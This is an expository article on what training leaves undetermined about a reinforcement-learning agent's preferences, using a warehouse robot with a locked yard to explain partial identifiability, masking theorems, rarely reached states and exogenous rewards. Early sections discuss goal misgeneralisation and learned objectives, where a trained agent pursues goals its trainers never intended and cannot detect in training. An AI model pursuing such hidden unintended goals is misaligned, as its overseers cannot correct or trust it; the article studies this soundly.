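# What training leaves open about an AI's preferences over states it could not reach or influence

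## A small example and the terms needed

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) takes actions, receives a number that scores each result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. The rule that assigns these numbers is called a reward function. Two reward functions can differ over a room the agent cannot enter, or over weather it cannot change, and still produce the same behaviour in training. An observer who sees only that behaviour cannot tell which function describes what the agent has come to prefer. Researchers who study how to learn reward functions from data call this problem partial identifiability. A related problem in training neural networks is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal that its trainers did not intend.

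### The warehouse robot

A warehouse robot starts every training episode at a loading dock, D. It can drive to shelf A, which ends the episode, or to shelf B and then to a corner, C, where the episode also ends. The trainers give it a reward of 1 for arriving at A and 0 for arriving at B or C. They apply a discount of 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later. With these numbers, the robot learns to drive to A.

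A door in the dock leads to a yard, Y, but no action available in training opens the door. A lamp hangs outside, and the robot always sees it through its camera, but the lamp is on in half of the episodes whatever the robot does. The trained robot could visit corner C but never does.

Two candidate descriptions of what this robot has learned to prefer both assign 1 to A and 0 to B and C, as the trainers do. They differ only on the yard, to which R₀ assigns 0 and R₁₀₀ assigns 100.

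| Route from D | Open to the robot | Total under R₀ | Total under R₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | always | 1 | 1 |
| To B, then C | always | 0 | 0 |
| To Y | only once the door is open | 0 | 100 |

While the door is shut, only the first two routes are available. Under either description, the robot chooses between outcomes worth 1 and 0, and it drives to A in every episode. The two robots' training records are therefore identical, no matter how long training lasts. If somebody then opens the door, the robot with R₁₀₀ drives to the yard, while the robot with R₀ still drives to A because the yard is worth nothing to it.

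The trainers could not have prevented this by including a value for the yard in their scoring rule. Even if they had assigned −1,000 to Y, no episode would ever have received that score, and training would have gone exactly as before.

The prediction about the open door assumes that the robot works out its route from its learned preferences, and does so again when the warehouse changes. A robot that had only stored the instruction "at D, drive to A" would drive past the open door to A, and R₁₀₀ would then be a poor description of it.

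### States, policies and returns

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For the robot, it consists of a place and a lamp setting, which makes ten states. An action is a move the robot can make in a state. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The robot's wheels never slip, so each move has one certain result, and the only random thing in the example is whether the lamp is on. Opening the door changes the dynamics by adding a move from D that ends in Y.

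A policy says what the agent does in each state, either outright or as a set of probabilities over actions. The trained robot's policy is to go from D to A with the lamp on or off, and to go on to C should it ever find itself at B. The return of an episode is its discounted total of rewards,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ for the second, and γ is the discount. A discount below 1 favours early rewards and keeps the total finite even if an episode never ends. An optimal policy is one whose expected return, averaged over starting states and over any luck along the way, no other policy exceeds. There may be several, because policies can tie.

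Together, these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) write it as the tuple (𝒮, 𝒜, τ, μ₀, R, γ) in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

| Entry | Meaning | In the warehouse |
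|---|---|---|
| 𝒮 | the set of states | D, A, B, C and Y, each with the lamp on or off |
| 𝒜 | the set of actions | the drives between places |
| τ | the dynamics | D to A, D to B, B to C; no way into Y while the door is shut |
| μ₀ | the chances of each starting state | D with the lamp on, ½; D with the lamp off, ½ |
| R | the reward function | 1 for arriving at A, 0 for B and C |
| γ | the discount | 0.9 |

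Skalse and colleagues let R depend on the whole transition, meaning the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it arrives in. The robot's rewards depend only on where it arrives. Skalse and colleagues' model runs forever, so they represent the end of an episode as a final state that leads back to itself with a reward of 0. A and C therefore add nothing after the robot arrives.

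A state is reachable if some possible sequence of moves from a starting state passes through it. By this definition, C is reachable in training and the yard is not. Reachability depends on τ and μ₀, so opening the door makes the yard reachable even though neither the yard nor the robot has changed.

### Training reward and learned reward

The R in the warehouse's tuple is the training reward, the reward function the trainers use to score the robot. The learned reward is the reward function that represents the trained robot's preferences, and R₀ and R₁₀₀ are two candidates for it. The trainers know the training reward because they wrote it, but they have to infer the learned reward.

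The two can differ in less artificial settings than a locked yard. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned "go to the corner" scores almost as well in training as one that has learned "go to the cheese". The paper sorts training environments by whether they can expose this difference. An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training in such an environment never penalises an agent for pursuing the substitute goal perfectly.

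Mazes with the cheese away from the corner expose the corner-seeking mouse, and a trainer who thinks of such mazes can add more of them. With the warehouse door shut, every episode is non-distinguishing, so the trainers have no distinguishing episodes to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that trainers can use distinguishing environments once they have found them, and concede that the problem may need other assumptions where no such environment is accessible before deployment.

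*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the objective that a trained system uses in its internal search from its "behavioral objective", the one that perfect inference from its behaviour would recover. The robot can "represent" a learned reward, as defined here, without storing it as a list of numbers. But we must specify which behaviour the objective is inferred from. Perfect inference from the robot's behaviour in training would return both R₀ and R₁₀₀, while its behaviour with the door open would distinguish them.

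Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether trained networks have settled preferences over things on which training never scored them. They trained small agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, sometimes followed by a second stage with its own goal object. Some agents trained in mazes that also held a second, unrewarded object, but 108 agents never met two objects at once in training. The researchers then gave these 108 agents a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 episodes per pair. The training objective did not constrain these choices.

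For each agent, the researchers fitted one score per object using three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy. So these agents ranked the objects fairly consistently, although they were never trained to compare any two. The networks were small, and scores for coloured shapes are much less than a full reward function, but the result makes it reasonable to expect an answer when we ask what an agent prefers outside its training.

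### Identifiability

A reward function is identifiable from a source of data if unlimited data from that source would determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if the data would narrow it only to a known set of alternatives. Skalse and colleagues write f(R) for everything the source would yield, in the limit, if R were the true reward function. The data identify R if no other reward function R′ has f(R′) = f(R). For the robot, let f(R) be the behaviour of an optimal agent in the warehouse with the door shut. Then f(R₀) = f(R₁₀₀), so the data do not identify the learned reward.

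Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this problem remains even with unlimited data. An observer can estimate how often the lamp is on roughly after ten episodes and almost exactly after a million, but the extra episodes add no information about the robot's preference for the yard. Kang (2026) states the general result in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If two reward functions lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator that uses only those data can separate them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even a perfect view of the agent's behaviour would not solve the problem, and they credit this observation to work by Stuart Russell in 1998.

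Identifiability is always relative to a particular source of data. Episodes with the door open would distinguish R₀ from R₁₀₀ at once. A failure of identification does harm only if the remaining alternatives lead to different results in the intended use. If the owner keeps the door locked permanently, either robot would work equally well.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The observer knows the states, the actions and the dynamics, watches the agent act, and looks for an R under which those actions are optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal in a Markov decision process. According to a recent review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they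 hoped to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for building artificial agents. They found that many reward functions fit any observed policy, a difficulty they called degeneracy. The all-zero reward function is always one of them, because if every result is worth 0, every route has a return of 0 and every policy is optimal. It fits the robot's drive to A and would have fitted a drive to C equally well.

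The algebra is short. In the version that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give of Ng and Russell's theorem, a policy is optimal for R exactly when, for every alternative action,

(P − P′)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is the list of rewards, one for each state, P is the table of next-state probabilities under the observed policy, P′ is the corresponding table under the alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the return from each state if the agent keeps to its policy. The inequality thus requires that no single departure from the policy, in any state, leads to a higher return. If R is 0 in every state, the left side is 0 for any policy and any dynamics, so the condition holds.

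Someone who has watched a robot drive to the same shelf ten thousand times may reasonably conclude that it is not indifferent and rule out the all-zero reward. Amin and Singh make a similar allowance in their definition of success, which doesn't require an algorithm to recognise an agent whose rewards are the same everywhere. Ruling out the all-zero reward still doesn't settle how the robot values the yard. R₀ and R₁₀₀ both put A strictly above the other route, so both explain why the robot always chooses A. They differ only about the yard, which the robot has never been able to enter.

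As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function in the set under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Amin and Singh describe a common form of the rule that also penalises large rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. In the warehouse with the door shut, Y doesn't affect the margin between the two available routes, so the penalty alone determines Y, giving 0. The method would assign the yard 0 whether the robot had R₀ or R₁₀₀.

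## States that no action can reach during training

If the yard stays locked throughout training, the score the trainers assign to it has no effect on the robot that training produces. The value the finished robot places on the yard also has no effect on its behavior while the door is shut.

These similar-sounding claims concern different reward functions. The claim about the trainers' score is about the training reward, and it holds for any learning method, even one that produces a robot with no preferences. The claim about the robot's own value is about the learned reward, and it depends on how the robot turns preferences into actions.

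### The trainers' score for the yard

Suppose two teams of trainers use the same scoring rule, except that one scores the yard 0 and the other scores it −1,000. Each team trains a robot with the same learning algorithm, initial network and random seed (the number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices). We can show by induction that the two training runs never diverge.

1. Before the first move, the two robots have identical networks and stand in the same starting state.
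2. Suppose the runs have matched up to some move. Identical networks and identical random numbers produce the same next action, and the same action in the same state, again with identical random numbers, leads to the same next state.
3. Since the robots have just made this move from a starting state, it is a reachable one. The two scoring rules agree on every reachable move, so both robots receive the same reward.
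4. The learning algorithm then makes the same change to both networks, and the runs still match at the next move.

The two teams therefore end up with robots that have identical networks. If they use different seeds, their robots may differ, but any given robot is as likely to come from one team as from the other.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the learning algorithm is or how long training lasts. More exploration doesn't help either, because no sequence of actions leads to an unreachable state.

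The argument assumes that the training process evaluates the reward function only on transitions the agent experiences. Trainers can break this assumption without meaning to, letting the yard's score affect training even though the robot never goes there. If they rescale rewards by dividing by the largest absolute value in the table, an entry of −1,000 for the yard shrinks the reward for shelf A from 1 to 0.001, and the robot learns from different numbers. The assumption also fails if the robot trains partly on imagined episodes, in which a model of the warehouse predicts what would happen with the door open and the trainers' rule scores the prediction, or if the trainers give the robot the whole reward table and let it plan from that.

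If no action can take the robot into the yard during training, the trainers' wishes about the yard don't affect the robot they get. A team that most wanted to keep the robot out of the yard would get the same robot as a team that never thought about the yard. The robot may still end up with a definite preference about the yard. For example, some learning algorithms might reliably produce robots that avoid unfamiliar places, but they would do so whatever score the trainers had given the yard.

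### The robot's own value for the yard

Now take a finished robot and ask what it prefers. The candidates are again R₀ and R₁₀₀.

For any policy π and any transition x, let d(x) be the number of times the robot can expect to make that transition under π, with later occurrences discounted. The expected return of the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards,

J(π) = Σ d(x) R(x),

and for two reward functions R and R′ the difference in expected return is

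J′(π) − J(π) = Σ d(x) [R′(x) − R(x)].

If R and R′ differ only on unreachable transitions, every term of this sum is 0. The bracket is 0 for reachable transitions, where the two functions agree, and d(x) is 0 for unreachable ones, since no policy makes them. So every policy has the same expected return under both functions. For example, a robot that drives to A with probability p, and otherwise to B and C, has an expected return of p under both R₀ and R₁₀₀.

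The two functions agree on the best policy, and they also rank all the other policies in the same order, with the same gaps between them. A robot that makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often, will therefore make each mistake as often under R₀ as under R₁₀₀.

To conclude that equal returns produce identical behaviour, we have to assume that the robot's learned reward affects its choices only through returns. Skalse and colleagues make an assumption of this kind explicit for optimal agents, to exclude those that encode extra information about their reward function in how they choose between equally good actions. For instance, if two lanes to shelf A gave the same return, a robot might take the left lane whenever it valued the yard highly. Anyone who knew this could then learn something about how much the robot valued the yard by watching it drive to the shelf.

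A robot with false beliefs could also reveal by its behavior whether it had R₁₀₀ or R₀. A robot with R₁₀₀ would ram the door if it thought that would open it, but a robot with R₀ would not. The equation above uses the true dynamics, so it covers a robot that has learned that the door stays shut.

The planning robot shows that one of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Its trainers gave it the full reward table, so their score of −1,000 for the yard becomes part of what it prefers. But while the door is shut, it plans the same route as a robot whose table has 0 for the yard, so an observer of its behaviour in training cannot detect the score's effect.

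### What survives when the observer has better data

An observer who has recorded a robot's flawless drives to A might hope to learn more from richer data. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much several kinds of data can reveal, assuming an unlimited supply of each.

They describe the freedom that remains with an operation called masking. Given a set of transitions 𝒳, a reward function R₂ is a mask of 𝒳 from R₁ if

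R₁(s, a, s′) = R₂(s, a, s′) for every transition (s, a, s′) outside 𝒳.

The rewards inside 𝒳 can take any values. R₁₀₀ is a mask of R₀ in which 𝒳 contains the transitions that end in the yard. These transitions are all unreachable because the robot cannot get to the yard.

A transition can be possible but unreachable. With the door shut, the move from D to Y is impossible because the dynamics give it probability 0. A drive from one end of the yard to the other is possible, since it would work if the robot were in the yard, but it is unreachable because no route from the dock leads to its starting point.

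Four of the theorems cover data about whole trajectories that begin in a starting state. In all four, the data leave the rewards for unreachable transitions undetermined, among other things.

| What the observer records | Theorem | What else the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How often a noisy agent follows each trajectory | 3.4 | potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| The exact return of each trajectory | 3.7 | potential shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state |
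| A noisy judge's choices between pairs of trajectories | 3.9 | potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | 3.12 | the same shaping, and the unit in which rewards are measured |

Potential shaping moves reward between successive steps in a way that cancels out over an episode. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing the average reward. All four results are exact, meaning that the listed changes and their combinations never alter the data, and every other change does.

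Theorem 3.4 covers two kinds of noisy agent, both of which give every action some chance of being chosen. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage (its return minus the best available return) and β sets how strongly the agent favors actions with higher returns. A maximum causal entropy agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random.

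In the warehouse, driving to A has an advantage of 0 and driving to B has an advantage of −1. With β = 2, a Boltzmann-rational robot goes to A in 88% of episodes and to B in the other 12%. An observer who knows β can work backwards from these frequencies,

½ ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1,

and learn that the A route is worth 1 more than the other. The robot that always drives to A reveals only that A is better. The noisy robot's mistakes thus supply real information about the gap between the routes. They supply none about the yard, because the robot cannot enter the yard by mistake either.

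In Theorem 3.7, somebody reports the exact return of each episode, which is 1 for the drive to A and 0 for the drive to B and C, so the observer doesn't have to infer anything from choices. In Theorem 3.9, a judge watches two episodes and picks the better one, making more errors when the returns are close. At β = 2, the judge prefers the drive to A 88% of the time. In Theorem 3.12, a person can also compare gambles, such as an even chance of either of two episodes against a third episode for certain. None of this feedback can cover an episode that passes through the yard, because there are no such episodes.

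One lemma supports the theorems about returns, comparisons and lotteries. It concerns two reward functions whose returns differ by the same constant on every possible trajectory from a starting state. This happens exactly when the functions differ by potential shaping, with that constant as the potential of every starting state, and by a mask of unreachable transitions. One direction of the proof is easy because trajectories from a starting state never contain an unreachable transition.

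The other direction depends on reachability. For any reachable state s, we can fix one route from a starting state to s and compare the trajectories that begin with it. These trajectories differ only in what follows s, so if the two reward functions disagree by a constant on the complete trajectories, they must also disagree by a constant on everything that follows s. That constant serves as the potential of s. No route from a starting state leads to the yard, so we cannot make this comparison there, and the rewards there remain unconstrained.

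An observer could learn more about the robot's rewards from its complete policy, which includes what it would do in places it never goes. When Skalse and colleagues analyse complete policies instead of trajectories, only the rewards for impossible transitions stay wholly unconstrained, rather than those for all unreachable transitions. Knowing how the robot would drive around inside the yard would constrain the rewards for those drives. It still would not determine a separate reward for the move from the dock into the yard, which is impossible while the door is shut. A judge who compared hypothetical fragments of trajectories, such as two drives across the yard, would have a similar limit.

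The theorems also assume that a reward function can assign each transition its own value. If we knew that the robot's preferences depended only on the colour of the floor, for example, we might be able to infer from its choices among reachable places how it values a yard with the same colour floor. Without such a restriction, any value that a learning algorithm reports for the yard comes from the algorithm rather than from the robot's choices. Skalse and colleagues similarly point out that when two environments have very different reachable states, the values that a reward function learned in one assigns in the other depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

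### States the robot could visit but does not

The trained robot never visits B or C, so an observer of its episodes sees as little of them as of the yard. But the robot could have gone to B or C, and its decision not to go is evidence about how it values them.

Hold the reward for A at 1. Driving to B and then C brings a return of R(B) + 0.9 R(C). If the robot is optimal and never takes this route, then

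R(B) + 0.9 R(C) < 1.

The yard does not appear in this condition, so it can have any value, regardless of the values of B and C. The table shows the condition applied to a few values of B and C.

| R(B) | R(C) | Return of the route to B and C | Does it fit a robot that always drives to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 50 | 45 | no |
| −44 | 50 | 1 | no, the routes tie |
| −44.1 | 50 | 0.9 | yes |

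The robot might therefore value the corner at 50, fifty times as much as the shelf it always drives to, so long as it dislikes passing B enough. Its behaviour rules out certain pairs of values for B and C, but no value of either on its own.

This is because the robot never has to judge B or C separately. It chooses once, between the A route and the whole of the other route, so the observer learns only one thing about the sum from its refusal. If a second road led from B to another corner, C₂, the robot's refusal would show that each route through B totals less than 1. The observer would then have a second inequality, R(B) + 0.9 R(C₂) < 1, but each inequality would still concern the total for a route.

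Theorem 3.6 states this for any Markov decision process. Let 𝒪(s) be the set of actions that count as optimal in state s. A reward function R′ fits the observed trajectories if there is some function Ψ, with one value per state, such that

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a belongs to 𝒪(s). Here S′ is the next state and E averages over its possible values. In states the agent visits, 𝒪(s) must consist of the actions it is seen to take. In all other states, 𝒪(s) can be any set with at least one action in it.

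Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under R′. In the warehouse, Ψ(D) is 1, which comes from the drive to A. The only move from B leads to C, so Ψ(B) = R(C). Substituting both values into the condition for the move from D to B again gives R(B) + 0.9 R(C) < 1.

Skalse and colleagues explain that rewards are effectively unconstrained in unvisited states, except that a transition out of the visited states may have to "compensate" for the value of what lies beyond it. The move from D to B is such a transition. A reward of −44.1 for that move is a large enough penalty to keep the robot away from the 50 in the corner. The yard needs no such penalty because the door already keeps the robot out.

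The theorem assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. If the two routes were equally good, the robot would therefore sometimes take the road to B, and it never does. Without this assumption, an action the agent never takes might still be as good as the one it does take, and the all-zero reward function would again fit any behaviour.

An observer can learn about B and C in ways that don't work for the yard. A noisy robot sometimes takes the road to B, and an observer can work out the total for that route from how often it does, as with the 88% and 12%. Trainers can also start an episode at B. Both methods leave the building as it is, but to learn about the yard, somebody has to open the door or put the robot on the other side of it.

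The trainers' scores for B and C can affect training, unlike their score for the yard. A robot that ends up driving to A every time will usually have tried the other road while learning. If the trainers had scored the corner at 50 and left B at 0, those early trips would have returned 45, and the robot would probably have learned to drive to C.

### States the robot almost never reaches

Only transitions that occur in a run can affect its outcome, so the step-by-step argument about training also applies to a reachable state that the robot happens never to enter. We know in advance that the robot will never enter an unreachable state, but whether it enters a rare one depends on chance.

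Suppose a worn latch lets the robot through to the yard in one episode out of 100 million. The yard is now reachable, and the theorems no longer mask it. If the trainers run a million episodes, the chance of at least one visit is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In the other 99% of training runs, a score of −1,000 for the yard produces exactly the same robot as a score of 0. The trainers would need about 300 million episodes to have a 95% chance of a single visit.

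How much the robot learns from that one visit depends on the learning method. A simple learner might keep a table of estimated values and move an estimate one tenth of the way towards each reward it receives. A single reward of −1,000 would then move its estimate for the yard from 0 to −100, where it would stay until the next visit. A neural network uses the same numbers for many states. One visit causes one adjustment among a million or more, and later episodes in the dock may undo it. The lamp is also either on or off during the visit, so the robot has to generalise to the other case.

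What an outside observer can learn about the robot's preferences from its visit to the yard depends on whether the robot chose to go there. If it could have driven to A and chose the yard instead, an optimal robot must value the yard at 1 or more. That rules out R₀, but the value could still be 2 or 100. If the robot merely rolled through the gap, the visit is no evidence of what it prefers.

Some learning methods are designed to leave out rare states. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) describes an algorithm that infers rewards from indirect feedback. For each possible final state, the algorithm learns a policy for reaching that state as often as possible. It then counts how often the policy succeeds and keeps only the states it can reach often enough for reliable learning. Omitting the rest adds negligible regret (the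 return lost relative to the best policy).

Ignoring a state that training almost never reaches is sensible when rewards are bounded and the chance of reaching it stays the same after training. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit per episode at a shelf, and a latch keeps it out of a yard in all but one of every 100 million episodes. If the reward for entering the yard is between 0 and 1, it can change the expected return by at most 0.00000001. But if entering the yard did a billion units of damage, the expected loss would be 10 units per episode, ten times what the robot earns at the shelf. And if the latch fails completely after training, the robot will no longer enter the yard only rarely, and it will do so with preferences that training probably did nothing to shape.

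### Probability zero and zero curvature

The warehouse has ten states, so it is easy to list the reachable ones. A real robot's position varies continuously, and any exact point on an open floor has probability zero even though nothing blocks the way to it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, where a mask of unreachable transitions is no longer the right description. Behaviour identifies a reward function only up to potential shaping and changes on events of probability zero. A robot that placed a value of 100 on one exact point of the floor would act just like a robot that placed no value on it, because a single point does not affect an average over all possible paths.

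Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result concerns agents that earn a bonus for randomness, like the maximum causal entropy agent above. They prove that the same events have probability zero for all such agents, whatever their reward functions. The proof relies on these agents never excluding an action entirely. What they can encounter therefore depends on the building and where they start, not on their preferences.

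Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reach the same limit in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study an algorithm that chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations, and they measure how badly each candidate reward function fits what the expert did. If the fit worsens quickly as one reward changes, meaning its curvature is high, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that reward. Where the curvature is zero, changing the reward leaves the fit as good as before, so no number of demonstrations can help. They trace zero curvature to potential shaping and to changes in reward at unreachable states.

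We can calculate the curvature for the warehouse. For a robot with a randomness bonus and β = 2, the best achievable value from the dock, bonus included, is

V = ½ ln( exp(2R(A)) + exp(2[R(B) + 0.9 R(C)]) ).

The curvature is the second derivative of V. With the trainers' values, changing R(A) gives a curvature of 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.21, so demonstrations carry information about A. R(Y) does not appear in the formula, so its curvature is 0. R(B) and R(C) appear only as a weighted sum. Raising R(C) by 1 and lowering R(B) by 0.9 leaves V unchanged, which is another case of potential shaping. Changing R(C) alone alters V, so demonstrations from this noisy robot can determine the sum but not how it divides between B and C.

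The directions of zero curvature are the same for every reward function the expert might have, so Villin and colleagues can calculate them before collecting any demonstrations, using a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The warehouse robot's trainers could do the same and learn from the floor plan alone that the yard's value will stay undetermined.

Training also leaves undetermined how the agent would behave in the yard. Villin and colleagues have to adopt a convention for what an agent does in unreachable states, such as choosing uniformly among its actions, because its behaviour there doesn't affect the trajectories or returns.

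They also bound the loss from using the estimated rewards in a new environment. The first part of the bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The second part, which more demonstrations do not reduce, depends on how large the rewards might be and how much the new environment relies on directions that none of the training environments could reveal.

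## Parts of the world the agent observes but cannot influence

Unlike the yard, the lamp outside the warehouse appears in the robot's training. The robot sees the lamp on in half of its episodes, so states with the lamp on are reachable, and the trainers can give them a score that the robot will receive. An observer still can't learn how much the robot values the lamp from its choices, because those choices don't affect whether the lamp is on.

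Researchers call the features of the world that an agent can affect endogenous and those it cannot affect exogenous. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) point out in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* that in many practical systems, the agent's actions directly influence only some of the state variables. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, give the example of an agent with a camera that walks beside a pond in a park. The agent can change its own position, but the ducks, the sunlight and the ripples on the water change regardless of what it does.

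### A bonus for the lamp

Suppose the robot's learned reward includes a bonus of 10 on its first move in every episode with the lamp on.

| Lamp | Return from A | Return from B, then C | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The bonus adds 5 to the average return of each route, so A's return is still higher by 1 and the robot drives to A every time. A bonus or penalty of 10,000 would not change its choice. The noisy robot with β = 2 still goes to A in 88% of episodes, with the lamp on or off, because the gap between the routes is still 1.

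### Why the exogenous part drops out

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result. They split each state into an endogenous part e and an exogenous part x, and require the dynamics to factor as

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | e, x, a).

The first factor contains neither a nor e, so the next exogenous state doesn't depend on the action or on anything the action has changed. But x can still affect e, since x appears in the second factor. For example, rain is exogenous even if it makes the robot's wheels slip.

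They also require the reward to be a sum,

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a),

in which the first term depends on the exogenous features alone. Write m_exo and m_end for the average values of the two terms, and V(e, x; h) for the best expected return with h steps left. The Bellman equation computes V by working backwards. It takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next state. Under the two assumptions, the equation splits:

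V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

V_exo(x; h) = m_exo(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h−1)]

V_end(e, x; h) = maxₐ { m_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, x′; h−1)] }

Only the last line contains a choice of action. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left.

1. With one step left, the best value is maxₐ { m_exo(x) + m_end(e, x, a) }. The first term is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum, and the value splits as claimed.
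2. Suppose the split holds with h−1 steps left. With h steps left, the best value is then maxₐ { m_exo(x) + m_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h−1) + V_end(e′, x′; h−1)] }.
3. Again, m_exo(x) moves outside the maximum. So does γ E[V_exo(x′; h−1)], because the chances of each x′ depend only on x.
4. The terms now outside the maximum add up to V_exo(x; h), and what remains inside gives V_end(e, x; h).

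Since V_exo doesn't depend on the policy, any policy that is optimal for the endogenous part is optimal for the whole problem. The same steps work for a non-optimal policy if we replace the maximum with the policy's own action, so from any given state, the exogenous reward shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

Dietterich and colleagues credit a similar result to an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bray. The published version, *Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Variables* (2019), uses the structure to speed up planning when the dynamics are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), an extended version of the 2018 paper, defines exogeneity causally and proves the decomposition under weaker assumptions about the dynamics.

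The number of steps h must be the same for every policy, and the warehouse doesn't automatically satisfy this condition. Driving to A ends the episode after one move, while driving to B takes two. If the robot collected the bonus of 10 with every move, then with the lamp on, B would return 10 + 9 = 19 and A would return 11, so the robot would go to B. The robot can't affect the lamp, but it could affect how many times it collected the bonus, so the example gives the bonus only once per episode.

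The lamp bonus is also potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is the potential. If Φ is −10 at the dock with the lamp on and 0 everywhere else, every move out of the dock with the lamp on gains 10 and no other move changes. By the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, a noisy agent's trajectories therefore don't reveal the bonus. Exact returns do, because the drive to A returns 11 with the lamp on and 1 with it off. A judge with the robot's preferences would also reveal the bonus by preferring a drive to A with the lamp on to the same drive with the lamp off.

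### What an exogenous reward does to training

Scoring the lamp differently in two training runs, unlike scoring the yard differently, usually makes the runs diverge, because the robot receives different rewards and its network changes by different amounts. The best policy is the same in both runs, but a run of limited length may not find it.

Consider a simple learner that averages the returns from each route and ignores the lamp. Without a bonus, a route returns the same number every time, so one trial of each is enough. With the bonus, the drive to A returns sometimes 1 and sometimes 11, a variance of 25. Dietterich and colleagues use a standard bound, under which

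N ≥ Var / (δε²)

trials keep the error of the average within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To estimate a route's value to within 0.5, half the gap between the routes, with 95% confidence, the bound asks for 25 / (0.05 × 0.25) = 2,000 trials. The bound is loose, and about 400 would do in practice, but without the bonus the learner needs only one.

This learner could solve its problem by keeping separate averages for episodes with the lamp on and off. That is harder if the exogenous feature keeps changing during an episode. In a talk on the paper, Dietterich and colleagues gave the example of a car that learns to drive its owner to work. Other drivers determine most of the travel time, and the traffic at the start of the trip doesn't determine the traffic later.

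Their remedy is to estimate the exogenous part of the reward and subtract it. Two algorithms, one global and one stepwise, search recorded transitions for combinations of state variables whose next values, given their current values, are uncorrelated with the action and the rest of the state. A regression then predicts the reward from these combinations, and the learner trains on the difference between the actual and predicted reward.

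The researchers tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state. One test used a simulator built from five days of hourly data from a mobile network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal threshold at which users could switch frequency bands, and its reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many people are using the network. Q-learning converged in 165 steps when the exogenous part of the reward was removed. With the full reward, it had made 73% of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to make the rest.

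One experiment used a system with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables and averaged the results over 1,500 runs. All the learners trained on the full reward for the first 1,000 steps, and the endogenous reward they earned fell. Once the algorithms had estimated the split between exogenous and endogenous parts, learners that trained on the endogenous reward did substantially better than the one that kept the full reward. Results were similar in a small road network with random traffic.

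Subtracting the exogenous reward doesn't always help. If it tends to be high when the endogenous reward is low, the two partly cancel, and the total is less noisy than the endogenous part alone. The bound on the number of trials improves only if

Var(exogenous return) > −2 Cov(exogenous return, endogenous return).

Dietterich and colleagues built a two-variable system that violates this condition, with 0.235 on the left side and 0.388 on the right. As they predicted, a learner that received the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one that received the full reward. Learners that used estimated splits kept pace with the full-reward learner, apparently because the algorithms had found more exogenous structure that the researchers hadn't noticed.

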